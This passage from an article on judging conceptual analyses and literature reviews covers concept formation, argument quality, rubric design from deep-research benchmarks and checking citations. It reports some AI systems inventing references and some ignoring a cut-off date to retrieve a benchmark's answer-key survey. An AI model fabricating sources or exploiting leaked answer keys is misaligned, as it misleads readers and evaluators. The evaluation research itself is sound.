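These criteria conflict, and Gerring thinks that forming a concept largely means choosing between them. His main example is "ideology", for which he counts at least 35 possible attributes. Some authors define an ideology as a system of ideas that promotes social change, others as one that prevents it. Making the concept coherent means dropping some of these attributes, which makes it less familiar. Gerring needs six attributes to distinguish ideology as sharply as possible from political culture, public opinion and other neighbouring concepts. But he also says that a good definition shouldn't have to list half a dozen, so differentiation conflicts with parsimony. And an author who looks for a catchy label may invent a word when a familiar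 one would do, so resonance can conflict with familiarity.

Gerring denies that parsimony and depth are directly at odds, because depth depends on all the properties that the instances share, including those outside the definition. "Rational animal" is a very short definition of "human", yet humans have much else in common. By contrast, he considers the American West a shallower concept than the American South, because historians can list fewer features that the western states share.

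The political scientist Barbara Geddes made one of these trade-offs openly when she defined administrative reform largely as hiring civil servants on merit. She admitted that this might not be the most important part of reform. She chose it because nearly all reform packages include it and it is the easiest part to measure accurately. Gerring thinks all authors should be this frank about why they chose a definition.

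An expert would compare a definition with its rivals, asking whether another term or set of attributes would have suited the study better. Complaining that a definition of "justice" is harder to apply than a definition of "chair" would be pointless, because the two are not rivals. A judge who thinks a definition is weak should therefore name a better one. The judge should also check how the definition affects neighbouring concepts. For example, if an author makes justice part of the definition of democracy, it becomes hard to ask whether a democracy is just.

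### The argument

A conceptual analysis can define its terms well and still argue badly. *Let's discuss! Quality Dimensions and Annotated Datasets for Computational Argument Quality Assessment* (Ivanova, Huber and Niklaus, 2024) describes a 2017 scheme that is often used in computational research on argument quality and has three main dimensions. *Logical* quality is whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. *Rhetorical* quality is how well the argument persuades its audience, and includes style, arrangement, emotional appeal and the author's credibility. *Dialectical* quality is whether the argument helps to resolve the disagreement, which includes answering counterarguments.

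For a conceptual analysis, the logical and dialectical dimensions matter most. Here is a short argument about free will to try them on:

> Nobody is to blame for what she could not avoid. If earlier causes determine everything we do, nobody can avoid anything she does. So if earlier causes determine everything we do, nobody is ever to blame.

The author has stated her premises, which already makes the argument easier to judge than most. It also looks valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. (Many good conceptual arguments are not valid in this strict sense. An analogy, for instance, can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, and then the judge has to ask how much support it gives.)

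The weak point is the word "avoid". The first premise seems obvious if we think of someone who would have failed however hard she tried, such as a person pushed off a ledge. The second is plausible if it means that, given the earlier causes, nobody was going to do anything else. If "avoid" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. The author can fix this by using the second meaning throughout, but then the first premise is no longer obvious and she has to argue for it.

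The author should also answer her strongest opponents. Some philosophers hold that we can be to blame even if earlier causes determine our actions, as long as we act on our own reasons. Replying only to people who say they "just feel free" would address a much weaker objection. Finally, her conclusion is only that nobody is ever to blame if earlier causes determine everything we do. They may not, so it would be overclaiming to say that nobody is ever to blame.

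Ambiguity is hard to notice when each step looks reasonable, even in technical work. The philosopher Carl Hempel found that a few plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. A simple version needs only two assumptions:

1. Evidence confirms any hypothesis that implies it.
2. Evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms whatever the hypothesis implies.

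Suppose it rained in Paris today. "It rained in Paris today and Jones will win the lottery" implies that it rained, so by the first assumption the rain confirms the whole statement. The statement also implies that Jones will win, so by the second assumption the rain confirms that Jones will win the lottery.

The two assumptions rely on different senses of confirmation, which Carnap distinguished. The first holds for incremental confirmation (leaving aside statements that were already certain or impossible), because the rain makes the combined statement more probable than it was. The second holds for absolute confirmation, because whatever follows from a probable statement is at least as probable. Neither sense makes both assumptions true. Gerring quotes a rule from the political scientist Giovanni Sartori that would catch such mistakes, which is to check that a term keeps its declared meaning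 throughout the argument. Checking each occurrence of the key term is worthwhile in model-written text, where the prose is smooth and the same word may recur dozens of times.

### Why persuasiveness is a poor substitute

It would be much cheaper to ask ordinary readers which argument they find convincing, and researchers have already collected plenty of this data. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of 103 datasets of rated arguments, found that researchers were most interested in rhetorical effectiveness. It suggests that this is partly because the ratings are easy to get, since users of debate sites and the Reddit forum ChangeMyView already rate how persuasive arguments are.

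A reader's verdict on an argument depends on what she already believed, and several of the studies that Ivanova and colleagues surveyed take this into account. The verdict may also depend on the argument's length. In one dataset, scores peaked for arguments of 210 to 270 characters, too short to state even the first of Gettier's cases.

Of the results on lay readers, the most troubling for anyone who relies on their judgments comes from a 2021 study that Ivanova and colleagues cite. In Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, the author states her claim, her evidence and the assumption that connects them. Arguments built on this model came out less clear than others in the study, and readers were much less inclined to agree with them. Toulmin's model may be a poor guide to writing, and Ivanova and colleagues ask whether researchers are using the right dimensions of quality. But if readers dislike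 arguments with explicit reasoning, a developer who rewards an AI model for persuading them may teach it to hide the assumptions an expert would want to examine.

Expert ratings have problems too. Raters of argument quality generally agree only moderately, and the 2025 review argues that some of their disagreement is legitimate, because more than one assessment of the same argument can be valid. Disagreements about whether a premise is true are still easier to discuss than disagreements about whether a text is convincing.

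### What machine-learning conferences ask for

The large machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML publish criteria for position papers. In 2025 NeurIPS asked for clear reasoning, evidence where appropriate, an important topic, and a discussion of at least one viable alternative view. It also told reviewers they need not agree with the position. This is good advice for judging conceptual analyses too, because reviewers will often have their own views.

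NeurIPS also asked whether the topic was likely to inspire constructive discussion. That criterion suits a conference better than an evaluation of conceptual reasoning, because people may discuss a provocative mistake for years. For 2026, NeurIPS lists the same criteria for position papers as for its other tracks (novelty, rigour and significance), but accepts a wider range of methods. ICML judges position papers primarily on whether they present a compelling position, whereas its main track emphasises original research and novel results.

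Acceptance at such a conference is only a rough sign of quality. NeurIPS received 657 position papers in 2025 and rejected 140 without full review. According to NeurIPS (2025), 496 papers remained after withdrawals and these early rejections, and it accepted 40, or about 8%. The organisers said they kept the number low partly to give each accepted author more attention, so they may well have turned down good papers. NeurIPS (2026) reported that around 35% of reviewers were unresponsive in 2025, and it planned to let authors and reviewers discuss the papers in the next round.

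NeurIPS does not currently accept AI-written papers for review under these criteria. In June 2026, it announced that people must write position papers substantially themselves and may use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The track's chairs acknowledged that careful use of AI can make researchers more productive, but considered AI-written papers an acute risk to peer review.

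## Turning criteria into a rubric

Experts who agree that a review should weigh conflicting evidence may still give the same review very different marks for it, because the criterion doesn't define weighing. A rubric leaves them less room to differ. Much of the recent evidence on how to write one comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Benchmark developers collect answers or reports with citations from several systems, have a model grade each one with a rubric, and compare some of the model's judgments with people's.

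### One rubric for every topic, or one per question

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies a single rubric to 50 report-writing tasks in 13 subjects. The rubric's 101 items draw on 80 published standards for reports, including PRISMA 2020, and ten experts reviewed the criteria. Of the items, 66 test whether a required component is present wherever the report needs it, and 35 test how well the report handles what it contains. Using the same items for every report lets Han and colleagues compare systems across subjects. They found, for example, that deep research agents do well on structure and style but often fail to state what a report covers and leaves out.

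However, a general rubric contains no knowledge of the topic. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a separate rubric for each of 101 questions, with 20 to 43 items per rubric. These rubrics can include the specific things a well-informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a particular treatment. But scores on different questions are not directly comparable, because each is a percentage of a different set of items.

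*RubricAtlas* (2026) takes a middle approach, collecting requirements from several expert reports of the same type. Someone judging literature reviews could likewise use one rubric for narrative reviews and another for systematic ones.

There is little direct evidence on which approach is best. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that question-specific rubrics worked better than general ones for training an agent, but that is a different use. Han and colleagues combined their general rubric with a list of requirements for each task, and agreement with experts fell when they removed either. That favours using both a fixed general rubric and a shorter one for each question.

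### Who writes the items

| | Source of the items | Questions | Items | Items per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | People | 101 | 2,593 | 26 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Expert-written articles | 132 | 9,430 | 71 |
| ResearchQA | Survey articles and a model's memory | 21,400 | 160,000 | 7.5 |
| DRBench Pro | Links between Wikipedia pages | 144 | 44,102 | 306 |

Sharma and colleagues did not let models write or suggest rubric items. One person drafted each question and its rubric, a second criticised the draft until both were satisfied, and a third reviewed the result independently. The paper calls these people experts, meaning that they have a strong scientific or technical background and are good at designing tasks, not that they specialise in each topic. Writing and reviewing the questions and rubrics took over 2,800 hours, or more than an hour per rubric item.

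*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) started from articles that experts had already written. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), the steps were automatic extraction, self-evaluation, manual revision and expert review. The expert review took over 400 hours, or about two and a half minutes per item, which is enough to notice an unclear item but leaves little time to consider what is missing from the list.

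*ResearchQA* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses survey articles in 75 fields to build rubrics. A model turned a section of a survey into a question and a reference answer, then wrote rubric items from both. It also wrote items from memory, seeing only the question. A final step merged the two lists, removed duplicates and kept the eight items that the model ranked as most important. About 61% of the items kept came from the surveys.

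Thirty-one annotators, nearly all PhD students, checked a sample of the items. They thought roughly 85% of those from each source deserved at least a sentence in the answer. The items written from memory were the most likely to be faulty. The annotators marked 11% of them as empty, wrong or unclear, and some of these items required the answer to cite a paper that doesn't exist.

The mined items only modestly improved a model judge's agreement with the annotators. When the judge just chose the better of two answers, it agreed with them 71% of the time. Adding its rubric scores to that choice raised agreement to 74%. The annotators agreed with one another 84% of the time.

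A rubric may also favour the kind of model that wrote it. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build their questions and rubric items, and Claude Opus 5 came first. They then rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6, a model from another developer, and tested four systems on both versions. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 percentage points to 2.6. This is a reason for caution but not proof of favouritism, because ten cases are few and the second version had new questions as well as new rubric items.

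Models can also spoil items that people wrote well. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand and rephrase their items, agreement between the judge and human graders fell by about 20 points on a 100-point scale. Adding short examples written by people raised agreement by one to three points. An item such as "cites a relevant trial (e.g. Adler's or Brandt's)" is therefore better than a paragraph explaining what relevance means.

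Someone with limited time can sensibly have a model draft items from several recent surveys and let experts correct them. Before seeing the draft, the experts should write down what a good answer must contain. Sharma and colleagues warn that people who only review a model's items may anchor on them. It is also hard to think of missing items while looking at a plausible list.

### Yes/no items and graded scales

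Two of the teams compared yes/no verdicts with a three-way choice between satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied. They measured agreement between model judges and people by macro-F1, which is 1 if all their verdicts match. Macro-F1 gives each possible verdict equal weight, even if one is rare.

| Agreement with people (macro-F1) | Judge | Yes/no | Three-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics, three agents' reports | GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |
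| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |
| DRBench Pro, 3,695 judgments of items | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| | Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |

Every judge scored higher with yes/no verdicts than with three-way ones, but the comparison overstates the advantage. A judge who guessed at random between equally common verdicts would score about 0.5 with two options and 0.33 with three, so some of the drop would occur even if the judge read just as well. Both teams also derived their yes/no verdicts from three-way ones by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removes every disagreement between those two. Using yes/no verdicts did not change the ranking of the three agents that Sharma and colleagues tested, although all of them scored lower without partial credit.

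The table shows that people and models disagree a good deal about what counts as partial. If a rubric's author wants to give half marks for an item, the item probably contains two requirements, and she should split it.

Some qualities, such as how convincing an explanation is, are hard to split into parts that are each present or absent, so a graded scale suits them better. Han and colleagues score all 101 of their items from 1 to 10, with a written description for each of five score bands. Scores on this scale agreed with experts more closely than scores on a five-point scale with descriptions or a ten-point scale without them.

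On such scales, an average over many items may be sound even when readers shouldn't trust the mark for any one of them. In ResearchQA, the judge rated from 0 to 4 how fully an answer covered each item. Its average differed from the experts' by only 0.11, but it gave the top mark 26% of the time, while the experts gave it 12% of the time.

### Weights and penalties

In DeepResearch Bench II, every item within a task counts equally. Sharma and colleagues instead give each item a weight from −5 to +5. An item weighted +4 or +5 is mandatory, which means that an answer without it is fundamentally flawed. Items from +1 to +3 are desirable but optional. Negative items describe faults, such as a factual error or an irrelevant digression, and cost the answer points if the judge finds them. The score is

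> (sum of the weights of all items met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

with half the weight for an item partially met.

Separating mandatory from optional items is useful because a score of 60% can mean either that a report lacks something essential or that it is sound but unpolished. However, the formula lets enough optional points make up for a missing mandatory item. AMSTAR 2 prevents this with its critical items. A judge who uses weights can prevent it too by listing any failed mandatory items next to the score.

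Averaging assigns weights too, even if nobody chose them. Han and colleagues average items into criteria, criteria into subdimensions, and subdimensions into dimensions. An item that is the only one under its criterion therefore gets more weight than an item that shares its criterion with four others.

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the method of combining item scores matters. Each of their items asks whether a report covers the relationship between two Wikipedia topics, and the items form a tree. The main topic is the root, ten research directions branch from it, and chains of related topics continue up to three steps from the root. Their *breadth* score gives the ten directions equal weight, so that a direction with many items can't dominate. For the *depth* score, a report earns credit for following a chain, but gets less credit for a distant topic if it skipped the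 link that leads to it. The overall score is the square root of breadth times depth. A report with 90% breadth and 10% depth gets 30%, whereas an ordinary average would be 50%.

Three experts rated 72 reports, six on each of 12 topics, for breadth, depth and overall quality. Huang and colleagues changed only how they combined the verdicts on the items.

| Rank correlation with experts | Final formula | Alternatives |
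|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.833 | 0.718 (levels of the tree balanced), 0.597 (simple share of items met) |
| Breadth | 0.777 | 0.714 (no credit from deeper topics), 0.592 (simple branch score) |
| Depth | 0.813 | 0.761 (no discount for skipped links), 0.664 (pairs of topics on the same path) |

So the same verdicts can agree moderately or closely with experts, depending on how the developer adds them up. The experts were also rating breadth and depth, which may have given those two qualities more weight in their overall ratings. Most rubrics aren't built from a tree, but any author can still group items by theme and average within each theme first, so that the theme with the most items doesn't decide the result.

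### Guidance on the topic

A judge with a good rubric may still lack the knowledge to apply it. For each task, Han and colleagues had an expert list what an adequate report must contain, leaving out matters of taste, and had a second expert in the same field check the list.

One of their tasks concerns value iteration, an algorithm that finds the best plan in a step-by-step decision problem by repeatedly improving its estimates. The guidance has 12 entries. According to one, the algorithm's guarantee of fast convergence requires bounded rewards, but doesn't depend on whether they are positive or negative. Another is that the answer should include at least one case in which the guarantee fails. A judge with this list will probably catch a confident but false claim that rewards must be positive, which a judge who knows only that the reasoning should be sound might accept.

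To test the effect of each component, two specialists independently gave each of 45 reports an overall mark from 1 to 5. The 90 ratings took 1.5 hours each on average, or about 135 hours in total. Five models then judged the same reports, first with no rubric and then with dimensions, detailed items and expert guidance added one at a time.

| What the judge received | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Same preference between two reports | Consistency among the five models |
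|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an overall judgment | 0.63 | 0.59 | 68% | 0.46 |
| Plus dimensions | 0.66 | 0.62 | 77% | 0.32 |
| Plus detailed items | 0.64 | 0.59 | 76% | 0.33 |
| Plus expert guidance | 0.73 | 0.71 | 84% | 0.55 |
| *One specialist against the other* | *0.81* | *0.74* | *79%* | |

The first three columns measure agreement with the specialists, averaged over the five models. The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the models give identical marks and 0 if they agree no better than chance.

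The detailed items alone did not improve agreement with experts. Both dimensions and items also left the models less consistent with one another than no rubric did. Only the guidance improved every measure. The items are still useful, though, because agreement also fell when Han and colleagues kept the guidance and removed the items. Apparently a judge needs to know both which qualities to look for and what they look like on this topic.

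The 84% does not mean that models judge better than specialists. The models were compared with the average of two specialists, which is less erratic than the single colleague each specialist was compared with. The correlations are also rough, because Han and colleagues computed them separately for each task, over only three reports. Swapping two neighbouring reports in a ranking of three lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.5.

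Guidance for a conceptual question can list the strongest known objections, the distinctions a careful author would draw, and the usual mistakes, though it can't state the right conclusion. For the argument about blame and determinism discussed earlier, it might include a warning that "avoid" can change meaning between the premises.

### A worked example

Consider again the invented studies of text reminders, in which Adler's trial found an effect, Brandt's rural trial found none, and Castro's patients chose for themselves whether to receive reminders. The criterion "weighs conflicting evidence" can become three yes/no items:

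1. The review reports that Adler found an effect and Brandt did not. (+2)
2. The review gives Castro's result less weight because her patients chose for themselves. (+4)
3. The review offers an explanation of the difference between the two trials that fits both, and presents it as untested. (+3)

A penalty item takes off 3 points if the review misreports any study's result. The positive weights add up to 9.

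The author-centred paragraph quoted earlier meets only the first item and scores 2/9, or 0.22. The paragraph organised around forgetting and transport meets all three and scores 1. Suppose a third review meets the first two items but offers no explanation, and also gives Adler's reduction as 20% to 4% when the true figure was 14%. It scores (2 + 4 − 3)/9, or 0.33.

The third review beats the first only because of the penalty's size. If the penalty were −5, the third review would score 0.11 and come last. Neither weight is obviously correct, so the author of a rubric should try the rubric on a few texts that experts have already ranked, and change the weights if its order differs from theirs. She should then test the new weights on other texts, since almost any rubric can be adjusted to reproduce the order of three texts.

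### How rubrics fail

A rubric item should state what the author must do with a fact. The easiest mistake is to reward a text for only mentioning it. If the second item above read "mentions that Castro's patients chose whether to receive reminders", the author-centred paragraph would pass even though it doesn't use the fact. Many items in ResearchQA have this form, such as whether the answer discusses a concept or includes examples.

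Such items also favour long texts, which mention more. Perplexity's deep research agent satisfied 76% of the ResearchQA rubrics when limited to about 250 words. Without the limit, it wrote 1,431 words on average and satisfied 85%. Some of the extra text was surely useful, but with only positive items in the rubric, a review loses no points for taking longer to read. Setting a length limit is the simplest remedy.

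A rubric can also accept only one answer where several would be reasonable. If the third item required the review to explain Brandt's result by transport, a review that explained it by poor phone reception in rural areas would fail, even though the two trials don't rule that out either. Items taken from a single source are especially prone to this problem. According to Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, a system may not consult the article behind a task and earns credit only by rediscovering its findings. A system that finds better evidence and reaches a different conclusion will therefore lose points. Some ResearchQA items also require one particular paper. The best system fully satisfied only 11% of the benchmark's citation items, perhaps partly because good answers cited other papers for the same point.

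Double counting is harder to see. A rubric's author might want to deduct points from a review that gives the three reminder studies equal weight. But that review has already lost 4 points on the second item for failing to discount Castro, so the deduction would penalize the same fault twice. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) describes a useful precaution, which was to have a senior consultant review the criteria specifically to remove overlaps. Another check is to look for pairs of items that nearly always get the same verdict and ask whether they test different things.

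Finally, a text may contain a good idea that no rubric item covers. Suppose a review points out that reminders also prompt some patients to cancel in advance, which lets the clinic offer the slot to someone else, so a study that counts only missed appointments may understate the benefit. This might be the most valuable sentence in the review, but it would earn no points. The rubric's author can add an open item that gives a few points for an important insight the rubric doesn't mention, provided the judge states the insight and explains why it matters. An expert can also take such ideas into account by comparing two reviews as a whole before she sees their rubric scores.

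These last problems are worse for conceptual analyses than for reviews, and the benchmarks give little help with them. When Li and colleagues built ResearchQA, they removed questions on which they expected experts to accept very different answers, which would exclude most conceptual questions. *RubricAtlas* leaves the validity of arguments out of its combined score because its general rules for checking validity need further testing. Graders can still use a rubric to check whether a conceptual analysis defines its terms, keeps their meaning fixed and answers a named objection, but judging whether the answer succeeds requires someone who can follow the argument.

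## Checking references, claims and coverage

A judge can check much of a literature review simply by looking things up. The work has five steps:

1. Confirm that each reference exists and that its details are right.
2. Split the text into claims.
3. Find the passage behind each citation.
4. Decide whether the passage supports the claim.
5. List the important work that the review leaves out.

The first four steps also work for whatever a conceptual analysis says about other authors, though not for its own arguments.

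### Does the reference exist?

The best place to start checking a reference is its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) looked up each reference by its DOI, tried the link if the DOI didn't work, and searched for the title if the link failed too. They called a reference a fabrication if the paper didn't exist, and a metadata mismatch if it existed but the model had got its title, first author, year, journal, DOI or link wrong. Fabrication is the more serious error because it leaves the claim without a source.

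A program that checks thousands of references needs a rule for references that only partly match a real paper. Tang, Duan and Cai (2025), in *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review*, searched the database Semantic Scholar and accepted a reference if at least 80% of its title matched a real paper's and one other detail was right. If the title was wrong, three other details had to match. On a sample of 100 references, the program's result matched that of the majority of three human checkers 86% of the time.

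An automatic flag is only a reason to check a reference more closely. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, started with 464 suspect references and confirmed by hand that 30 were invented. The manual check was conservative, so some of the others may be invented too. Still, a judge who trusted the flags could have made hundreds of false accusations.

Tang and colleagues made an early measurement of how often models invent references when they write from memory. They asked five models for ten references on the topic of each of 1,105 review articles. A checking program confirmed 52% of the references from the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 3% of those from the worst, a small version of Llama. When the models wrote a short review along with the references, the figures rose to 59% and 5%. For GPT-5, which was tested on newer articles, the program confirmed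 only 21% of the references when it listed them alone and 26% when it also wrote a review.

Tang and colleagues also measured how many of each model's references appeared in the human author's own list, and the results don't fit these figures. The papers in that list are all real, so the share of references that match it can't be larger than the share that are real. But for Llama, 8% matched the list and only 3% were counted as real. For GPT-5, the shares were 20% and 21%, which would mean that nearly every real paper it named was one the human author had cited. Either the program missed many real papers or it matched references to the human lists too loosely. If it missed real papers, the models cited more of them than the figures show.

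Their measure of factual consistency shows whether a model-written abstract agrees with the human author's abstract, not whether the cited sources support it. One automatic checker found agreement for 62% to 79% of the abstracts, depending on the model that wrote them, and another found it for 92% to 97%.

More recent audits still find many references that can't be confirmed. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), their share ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

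Results are much better for current models that search. Hell and colleagues checked references from three systems available in mid-2025 and found that 3% were fabricated and 64% had at least one wrong detail. ChatGPT Deep Research was the most reliable of the three, with no fabrications and 78% of its references entirely correct. In July 2026 they repeated one of their eight projects with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, and all 40 references they checked were entirely correct.

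Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested tools running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini on the literature about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. They found no invented references in the five searches they scored or in the three reviews the tools wrote, but two search reports gave the wrong titles for real articles. A sixth search, which they excluded because the tool had used the benchmark's public dataset, included an article that does not exist.

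Checking that references exist is still worthwhile, because invented ones are becoming more common in published papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study in *The Lancet* that found invented references in about one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

Deep research agents often cite web pages, which disappear more often than papers do. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. They counted a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it had none. The archive is incomplete, so some "invented" pages may once have existed. By this measure, 10.7% of the links from two deep research agents were invented, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary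 search. The difference comes entirely from Google's agent, at 13.3%, since OpenAI's had 3.5%, below the average for ordinary search.

These were 2025 systems, and the problem is fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%. A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

### From citations to claims

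A sentence often makes several claims, and its citation may support only some of them. The invented review of text reminders contains the sentence "Adler's randomised trial found that reminders cut missed appointments from 20% to 14% at a city hospital, where forgetting was the main reason for absence." It makes three claims: that the trial was randomised, that reminders had this effect at a city hospital, and that forgetting was the main reason for absence there. According to *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), scoring whole sentences instead of claims rewards unnaturally short sentences. A judge can also split a sentence too finely. "Reminders cut missed appointments" is a broader claim than the review made, so the judge has to keep "at a city hospital" with it.

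The next step is to find the passage in the source that should support the statement. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a model to list every statement with a citation, fetched the cited pages, and then used the model to pick the most relevant passage and compare it with the statement. The sources supported 79% of the cited statements from OpenAI's deep research agent and 73% of those from Google's. When o3, the model behind OpenAI's agent, worked with ordinary search tools, the sources supported only 31% of its cited statements.

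One report credited "Kulkarni et al." with a method for training models to write database queries. The linked paper described the method, but Kulkarni was not one of its authors. A judge who checked only the description would have passed the sentence, so judges also need to check the attribution.

Reading only abstracts saves time, but it can lead a judge to fail a good citation because the abstract omits the detail that the review cites, or to pass a bad one because the abstract omits an important caveat. *MedCite* (2025) told its human judges to read only abstracts, and *SurGE* (Su, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gave its automatic checker only titles and abstracts.

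Asking the model for its evidence in advance makes this step quicker. Al Kalbani and colleagues had three tools fill in a database with a row for each article, including a supporting quotation and its page number. A short program could then search for every quotation. All the quotations from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code were accurate. Google's NotebookLM changed the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations, and only 42 of the other 94 were on the page it gave. In its review, NotebookLM also credited a published article with a sentence from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

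Finally, the judge decides whether the passage gives full support, partial support or none. "None" doesn't mean that the claim is false. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that between 14% and 53% of the claims made by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok rested on pages that the system had retrieved but not cited. (How far to trust a model with this decision is a question for the section on model judges.)

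### Three scores and a worked example

Judges can summarise the results in three numbers:

> citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations
>
> citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims that need a citation
>
> coverage recall = important papers that the review cites ÷ all important papers

Reviewers need a rule for scoring citations that support only part of a claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) counts such a citation towards precision only if the claim's citations together support the whole claim and none of them does so alone.

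Here is an invented review with 20 claims, all of which need a citation, and 25 citations.

| Type of claim | Claims | Citations | Citations that count | Claims fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One citation, full support | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Two citations, each supporting a different half | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Two citations, one with full support and one with none | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| One citation, partial support | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
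| Three citations, one invented and two irrelevant | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| No citation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **25** | **18** | **15** |

Citation precision is 18/25, or 0.72, and citation recall is 15/20, or 0.75. Suppose the citations refer to 18 different papers, 12 of which are on an expert's list of 30 important papers. Coverage recall is then 12/30, or 0.40.

Small changes in the scoring rules change the scores a lot. According to *Seeing Through the MiRAGE*, an earlier metric called ARGUE required every cited document to support the whole sentence. Under that rule, only the first row would pass, and recall would fall to 0.50. Li and colleagues' match rate leaves out statements without citations, which would raise it to 15/18, or 0.83.

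Citation precision is measured in different ways too. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), human judges give a citation credit for partly supporting a claim, even when another citation supports the whole claim. The automatic version rejects a citation if it can't support the claim alone and removing it makes no difference. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) points out a flaw in this rule. If two sources support the same half of a claim, removing either one makes no difference, so neither gets credit.

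"Precision" also has other meanings in this literature. Tang and colleagues use it for the share of references that exist, which is 17/18 here. Li and colleagues use it for the share that appear in the reference list of a published survey. Anyone comparing two published precision scores should check how each was defined.

No single score is enough. As *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* notes, a system that cited every page on the internet for every claim would have high citation recall and very low precision. A system can also improve both scores by making fewer claims. Without the claims in the last three rows of the table, the invented review would have a precision of 0.90 and perfect recall, but the reader would learn less from it.

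### Which papers are missing?

Measuring coverage recall requires a list of important papers, and the easiest source is the reference list of a survey that experts have already published. Su and colleagues used the reference lists of 205 computer science surveys, and the systems they tested cited only 2% to 9% of the papers on those lists. Li and colleagues used 100 surveys and found a recall of 1% to 4%.

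Those scores are very low partly because the reports have short reference lists. The surveys in ReportBench cite 153 papers on average, while the reports from OpenAI's agent cite about ten. Even if all ten were in the survey's reference list, recall would be only about 7%. Li and colleagues sensibly treat recall as a secondary measure, since many of a survey's references support the same or overlapping statements.

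Length explains less of the low coverage in SurGE, where every system started from 100 papers retrieved by the same search program. On average, those papers included 37% of the survey's references, but every system cited less than 9% of the survey's references. Su and colleagues conclude that the systems are bad at selecting and using what they find. They compare the result with the 68% that the search program found in its top 1,000 papers, but 37% is the fairer comparison because the systems were given only 100.

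A survey's list also reflects its authors' choices. Su and colleagues acknowledge that such a list may be incomplete but call it the best available proxy for what experts consider central. Hell and colleagues show how much a good list can leave out. For each of eight research projects in physics, astrophysics and cosmology, a graduate student or postdoc working on the topic chose up to 50 important papers. Other students gave three AI systems the same background and goal and asked for references. The experts judged whether the systems' suggestions were relevant.

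| | References suggested | Also chosen by the expert | Other relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 219 | 17 | 118 | 84 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 157 | 18 | 119 | 20 |
| Gemini | 325 | 11 | 157 | 157 |

The experts chose 194 papers, so coverage recall was at most 9%. (Hell and colleagues report an overlap of under 6%, which is a share of the two lists combined.) Yet the experts considered 87% of ChatGPT Deep Research's suggestions relevant. A judge with only the experts' lists would have counted most of those relevant suggestions as irrelevant.

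The measured overlap is also somewhat too low, because a paper listed by both an expert and a system counted as a match only if both had put it in the same category, such as "review" or "highly cited". But the experts and the systems do seem to have searched differently. The systems stayed close to the project's keywords, while the experts included foundational work and papers from neighbouring fields. This may still be true of newer models. On the project that Hell and colleagues repeated, ChatGPT Pro 5.5 got every detail right but found only 4 of the expert's 14 papers, the same number as ChatGPT-4o.

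Another weakness of published answer keys is that an agent can find them. Li and colleagues gave each system a cut-off date to keep it from citing papers newer than the survey, but some systems ignored the date and retrieved the survey itself. The researchers had to add an explicit instruction not to cite it.

A list based on a clear rule is less open to dispute. Al Kalbani and colleagues used 102 articles from an earlier systematic search for the exact phrase "Spanish plume". The best of five tools found 42 of them, and the five together found 57. When the researchers logged in to their university library, Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. A low coverage score may therefore reflect subscriptions and websites that block automated visitors more than the model's ability, so anyone who reports one should say what the model had access to.

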